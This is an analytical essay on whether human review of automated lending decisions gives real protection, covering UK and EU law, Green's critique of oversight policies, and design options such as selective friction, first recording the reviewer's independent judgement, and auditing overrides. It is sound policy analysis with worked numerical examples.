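The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts the general ban on solely automated decisions and allows them subject to safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. A person affected by a significant automated decision must receive information about it and be able to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

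The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful. The test addresses reviewers who are involved in name only more directly than the GDPR does, but under both laws, a reviewer's rate of agreement with the system doesn't show whether the review was meaningful. A reviewer who checks the payslips and one who checks nothing may both agree with 98% of recommendations.

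Failing the test also has milder consequences in Britain. A British lender with only a nominal reviewer can often keep its automated process if it offers the safeguards, whereas an EU lender must first qualify for one of the exceptions. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiments with Chen, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and objected mainly that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, yet the policies still make questionable algorithms acceptable. Officials expect a person to catch a tool's mistakes, so they adopt one they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead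 of those who built or bought the tool.

In a hypothetical lending version, a regulator objects that a model's approval-rate ratio is only 0.7, and the lender answers that an employee reviews every refusal. The employee sees one file at a time and can't notice the gap, so the ratio stays at 0.7. If an applicant later complains, managers can point out that the employee was free to approve the loan.

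Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people usually can't avoid by going elsewhere, but this example applies to private lenders too. His objection is strongest when the regulator accepts the model because of the promised review. If the lender would use the same model anyway, adding a reviewer does less harm. The first objection also has exceptions, since the microloan evaluators who had fuller files and the reasons for the model's decisions improved on those decisions. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Green's alternative of institutional oversight as promising.

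One reply to Green is that review has purposes other than accuracy. Article 22 lets applicants state their case and contest the result, which is part of treating them with respect. The man whose severance payment the rating system overlooked had a reasonable complaint, even if the system is right about most people without an income. He needed someone who could listen to his complaint and had to answer it.

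The argument from dignity is strongest for reviews that an applicant requests. The applicant can supply a missing document or explain an unusual payment, which gives the reviewer information the model lacked. The argument is weak for nominal reviews, where the employee can't change the result and so only pretends to listen. Review on request also does little for people who never ask. If a lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants and five request a review, even a perfect reviewer leaves 95 mistakes uncorrected. Dignity is therefore a good reason to keep a right of review, but not to accept review as proof that a model is fair.

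Financial regulators have also begun to doubt that a human in the loop is enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider it more important to retain overall accountability. Three months earlier, firms at the Bank of England's roundtables had described agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, as a challenge to the whole idea of a human in the loop (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026).

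UK law makes a named senior manager accountable for results in their area, however the firm produces them. But Loftus observes in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* that it is less clear how a manager can meaningfully carry out this responsibility when AI works faster than any human oversight function. Accountability gives the manager a reason to test the system and limit overrides, which a junior reviewer usually can't do, but it doesn't specify which tests to run.

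The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, still emphasizes the people doing the work more. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the EBA has been meeting national authorities to make sure that human bankers adequately oversee processes that AI increasingly handles. The two positions are compatible if the accountable manager has to show that reviewers have enough time, information and authority to change a decision.

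## Proposals for making review and settings more dependable

Naming an accountable manager leaves open how that manager should organise the work. Researchers have proposed changes to which files reviewers see and in what order, how far anyone can change a setting, and what a lender must check before and after it relies on people. Most tests of these proposals so far have been in fields other than lending.

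### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Some banks send applications near the cutoff to a person. In a more general approach, the system measures its own uncertainty and handles uncertain cases differently. *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis by Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, compares two ways to do this. In *selective abstention*, the system withholds its recommendation on an uncertain case, and the reviewer decides alone. In *selective friction*, the reviewer sees the recommendation with a yellow flag warning that the model's prediction is uncertain.

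The analysis measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the estimated chance of repayment. H is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain either way. The lender sets a threshold, and the system intervenes in every case at or above it. With a threshold of 0.9, it intervenes when p is between about 32% and 68%.

That range suits a model that approves anyone more likely than not to repay. A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment has its hardest decisions near that cutoff, where entropy is only 0.72. If it lowered the entropy threshold for review to 0.72, it would also flag everyone down to a 20% chance of repayment, most of whom it should clearly refuse. Such a lender would do better to select applications for review by their distance from the cutoff. Neither method would catch a mistake the model is confident about.

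Friction can end in four ways.

| Uncertain recommendation | Reviewer's decision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Deny | The reviewer accepts an unreliable recommendation despite the flag |
| Approve | Deny | The reviewer acts on prejudice, or treats the flag as a reason to refuse |
| Approve | Approve | The reviewer checks nothing, and the borrower later defaults |
| Deny | Approve | The reviewer favours applicants who already have an advantage |

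Sargeant and colleagues find the second outcome the most troubling. The model's output favours an applicant, perhaps a recent immigrant with a short credit history, but the reviewer refuses her in response to a warning meant to protect her. The reviewer may know something relevant, but the design does not ensure this.

This can widen a gap even if reviewers treat everyone alike. Suppose the model is uncertain about 10% of group A and 25% of group B, because it has less data on group B. It leans towards approving half of these applicants, and reviewers refuse 40% of that half. Group A's approval rate then falls by 2 percentage points and group B's by 5. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found a similar problem in data on income and reoffending, where abstention increased the differences between groups in both errors and favourable decisions.

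Only the fourth outcome could correct a model's blind spots. *Unequal Uncertainty* casts doubt on whether it usually does, but the evidence it cites on lenders' overrides comes from a study of bail judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. This is a reason for caution about overrides by loan officers, though the study did not examine them.

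### Withhold the recommendation or flag it?

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared the two designs directly. They asked 198 members of the public whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The model was unsure about all the photographs and right on half of them. People who saw no message were right 58.4% of the time. Telling them only that the model had deferred to them raised this to 61.9%, possibly because they concentrated harder. The published averages imply about 59% for people who saw both that message and the model's prediction, a design close to selective friction.

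Withholding an AI's diagnoses also has side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians choose treatments for patients with breathing failure. The table covers the diagnoses the AI got wrong, plus a few correct ones that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
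|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding recommendations prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Some clinicians may have taken a missing recommendation as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. A loan reviewer might likewise take a missing recommendation as a sign against the applicant and refuse the loan. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, but a lender can't know in advance which recommendations are wrong.

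The legal argument favours the flag. Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule can amount to indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the lender can't justify it as proportionate. Abstention sends some groups more often into a slower and less consistent process, whereas friction keeps everyone in the same process. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider friction easier to defend, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions. A lender may have to choose between friction, which is legally safer, and abstention, which produced fewer mistakes with wildlife photographs.

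### An independent judgement first

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may read the file looking for reasons to agree with it. Software can show the file alone, record the reviewer's decision and only then display the recommendation. In Green and Chen's study, participants' estimates were most accurate when they worked in this order.

An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports showing the file first. Participants estimated a quantity after seeing a number that could sway them (an anchor). When they saw the anchor before the background information, their estimates were on average 51% as far from the anchor as the true value was. When they saw it afterwards, the figure was 68%, so the anchor swayed them less. The experiment varied only the order, and participants did not record a first judgement.

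Recording their own estimate first doesn't stop reviewers from being influenced by an AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. Raising the AI's estimate by 10 points raised the final answer by 4.4 points on average, while the same increase in the expert's own estimate raised it by 5.5 points. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not this improved their answer, and time pressure strengthened the effect.

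The record of first judgements is the more dependable benefit. If a reviewer's first judgement differs from the recommendation on 100 files, and the reviewer switches to the recommendation on 97, the lender knows that this person's review changes very little. The lender could not learn this from an overall agreement rate of 98%. The software guarantees that the reviewer enters a judgement before seeing the recommendation, but a hurried reviewer can enter "approve" on every file and wait for the recommendation. Managers would have to check how long the first judgements take and whether they ever vary.

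### Reasons for agreeing as well as overriding

Some US public agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may discourage careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to agree with the system than to override it.

Agreeing with a recommendation is often already the safer option for the person reviewing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation bear less of the blame if the decision goes wrong. A loan officer who has to write a page to override a recommendation, but nothing to accept it, has the same incentive to agree, and agreeing also saves work.

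Sargeant and colleagues therefore recommend recording whether the reviewer agreed and why. They think this is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but say researchers still need to find out which kinds of documentation improve decisions. The microloan trials showed reviewers the algorithm's reasons but did not test asking them for their own.

The obvious risk of requiring written reasons is that reviewers will use stock phrases. "Consistent with the score" fits every file, whereas a manager can check "payslips from March to May match the stated income." Even a specific reason is weak evidence of careful review if an AI assistant drafted it. Writing reasons also takes time, about 50 hours per 1,000 files at three minutes each. If the lender doesn't reduce the caseload, reviewers may read the files less carefully to make time for writing.

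### Keeping settings within bounds

A lender can let non-experts change a setting only within a permitted range, preview the effects, get an expert's approval and reverse the change if it goes badly. The second Taka experiment, which had live figures and an undo button, came closest to testing this approach, but the pooled settings still made the model less equal.

Limiting the range of each slider does not tightly limit their combined effect. In the earlier model with three items, the gap between citizens' and foreigners' average scores was 1.3. If users may change each weight by up to 25%, moving the most influential slider alone changes the gap by at most 0.15, but moving all three in the same direction can change it by 0.33. A foreigner with the average score for foreigners still gets a probability of 50%, while a citizen with the average score for citizens can get anywhere from 73% to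 84%. To limit results, the software has to test each combination of settings on a sample of applications and reject any that breaks a limit. This guarantees the limits only for that sample, so results for next year's applicants could still fall outside them.

A preview should show the effects side by side. The next table continues the earlier example, with 1,000 applicants in each group, a gain of 10 on each repaid loan, and a loss of 40 on each default.

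| | Cutoff 0.80 | Cutoff 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 800 | 830 |
| Group B approved | 600 | 650 |
| Approval-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Expected defaults | 140 | 158 |
| Expected profit | 7,000 | 6,900 |

Someone who hoped to reach a ratio of 0.8 can see that this change costs 100 and still falls short. The preview could also show what refused applicants would have to do to qualify. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* compares the smallest feasible change that would get each applicant approved. Two groups can have equal approval rates even though refused applicants in one need €50 more in monthly income and those in the other need €300 more.

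The number of defaults is the least reliable figure in the preview, because the lender has always refused people like the 80 additional applicants and so must rely on the model's own estimates.

Reversing a change to the cutoff also takes longer than clicking an undo button. If the lender receives 2,000 applications a month, it will have made 960 additional loans under the new cutoff by the time the first ones are a year old, and it can't take them back. It could try the new cutoff on a random tenth of applications, which would limit the additional loans to 96. But if 22.5% of those 96 borrowers defaulted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 31%. Since the lender breaks even at 20%, the trial wouldn't show whether these loans made money.

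### Choosing the aim and checking the setting

An expert who is asked to approve a setting may sign without checking it, or may reject it because of a personal view of fairness. Both failures are less likely if the expert's job is only to test whether the setting achieves an aim that other people have chosen.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how this could work at a hypothetical bank. Representatives of the people affected decide which groups to compare (women and men), who has a claim to benefit (applicants who would repay), and which pattern of justice to apply (*maximin*, which favours whatever is best for the worse-off group). Analysts then calculate the expected benefit to women who would repay and to men who would repay under each lending rule, and compare the rules by the lower of the two figures.

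Suppose one rule approves 78% of good payers among both men and women, and another approves 90% of the men and 84% of the women. Someone who wants equal approval rates will choose the first rule. Someone who follows maximin, which aims to make the lower rate as high as possible, will choose the second. People can choose between these aims without training in machine learning, though they would need it to estimate the percentages.

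The division is less clear in practice, because analysts have to decide how much a loan benefits someone. A small loan that prevents an eviction may matter more than a large one for a car. Analysts can change the result through such assumptions without anyone noticing. A lender could reduce this risk by showing the panel the results under several assumptions, and by returning the choice to the panel when no rule meets its aim. The example illustrates a procedure at an imaginary bank, so it is not evidence that real panels and analysts would keep to their roles.

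### Auditing overrides

An audit can compare how often reviewers override the model for different groups. The difficulty is that overrides are rare. To compare two override rates, a and b, the number of files a lender needs from each group is about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The factor 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For override rates of 3% and 6%, n is about 745 files per group, even though one rate is twice the other.

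A large lender may handle that many files in a day. A small one with 600 applications a year, 90 of them from a minority group, would need more than eight years. If it used all its files from the larger group, it would need only about 540 from the minority group, but collecting those would still take six years. With one year's files, it could reliably detect only a difference as large as 3% versus 13%.

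For such a lender, "no significant difference" is very weak evidence of equal treatment, and presenting it as proof would be misleading. The lender could instead have someone read every override, since 600 files produce only about 20 to 35. It could also pool its records with those of other lenders, although this would show only the group's average behaviour. Or it could give reviewers pairs of invented files that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's group, as long as the reviewers can't recognise the test. The cap on overrides described earlier needs no statistical test.

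Auditing individual reviewers is even harder. A German risk analyst who decides one or two cases a day would need more than four years to produce 745 files for each of two groups, even if the groups were equally large. Small numbers of cases also make it hard to find the loan officers who resemble Angelova and colleagues' best judges. Suppose an officer approves 20 applicants against the model's recommendation and 18 repay. That is well above the 80% needed to break even, but an officer whose approved applicants each had exactly an 80% chance of repaying would do at least as well about one time in five.

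An auditor who finds a difference between groups also has to explain it. One group may have more borderline files or more missing documents, so the auditor has to compare similar applications. That comparison still doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

### Dividing the work among reviewers, monitors and compliance staff

*Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes at least three layers of oversight, because different problems show up in different places. The lending examples in the table are invented.

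| Layer | What the person watches | Example of a problem | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One application | A payslip contradicts the recorded income | Override the recommendation |
| Systemic | Totals over weeks or months | Refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled | Retrain or stop the model |
| Compliance | Legal duties and reports from the other layers | The new refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group | Require a change |

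People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They also pass on problems they can't solve. For example, a case reviewer who sees three odd refusals of self-employed applicants can alert the person who has the totals.

The researchers illustrated the framework with examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, which is the closest to lending, an AI rates recorded job interviews but makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor or English isn't the applicant's first language. A hiring manager can ignore one applicant's score, technicians watch for shifts in the scores of whole groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem concerns fairness.

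Writing down these roles revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. At a lender, reviewers might assume that the monitoring team will catch any unfair pattern, while the team assumes that reviewers are correcting it. Naming one person who must respond to each type of alert would reduce this risk. The framework lets one person hold several roles, which a small lender may need, but a compliance officer cannot independently check their own overrides. The exercise tested whether people could use the framework to describe oversight, not whether it prevented harm.

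### Evidence before relying on oversight

Ben Green's alternative, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and then, if people are to oversee it, show that they can. Green would start with quick, cheap laboratory tests on members of the public, then test practitioners, and keep monitoring overrides after adoption. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report before approving the system.

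The right amount of human involvement depends on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By this standard, a lender with a well-tested model for small instalment loans could let the model make most decisions. A public programme that weighs defaults against help for poor households needs more discretion, so people should make its decisions unless research shows that a model helps them decide.

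A private lender has no elected body to approve its plans, but its board or a regulator could demand the same evidence. The lender could test its reviewers on old loans that the model recommended approving and whose outcomes are known. It would have to define success beforehand, since refusals can save money and still add errors. This test can't measure how well reviewers would correct wrongful refusals, because old loans include no refused applicants.

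Passing such a test would prove only that oversight worked under the test's conditions. Reviewers who know that someone is watching may read more carefully than they will a year later. A small live trial could also overstate how independent reviewers will be. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who follow an algorithm more readily the more often they see its recommendations. If loan officers behave this way, they will defer less in a pilot that shows recommendations on one file in ten than they will when every file has one.
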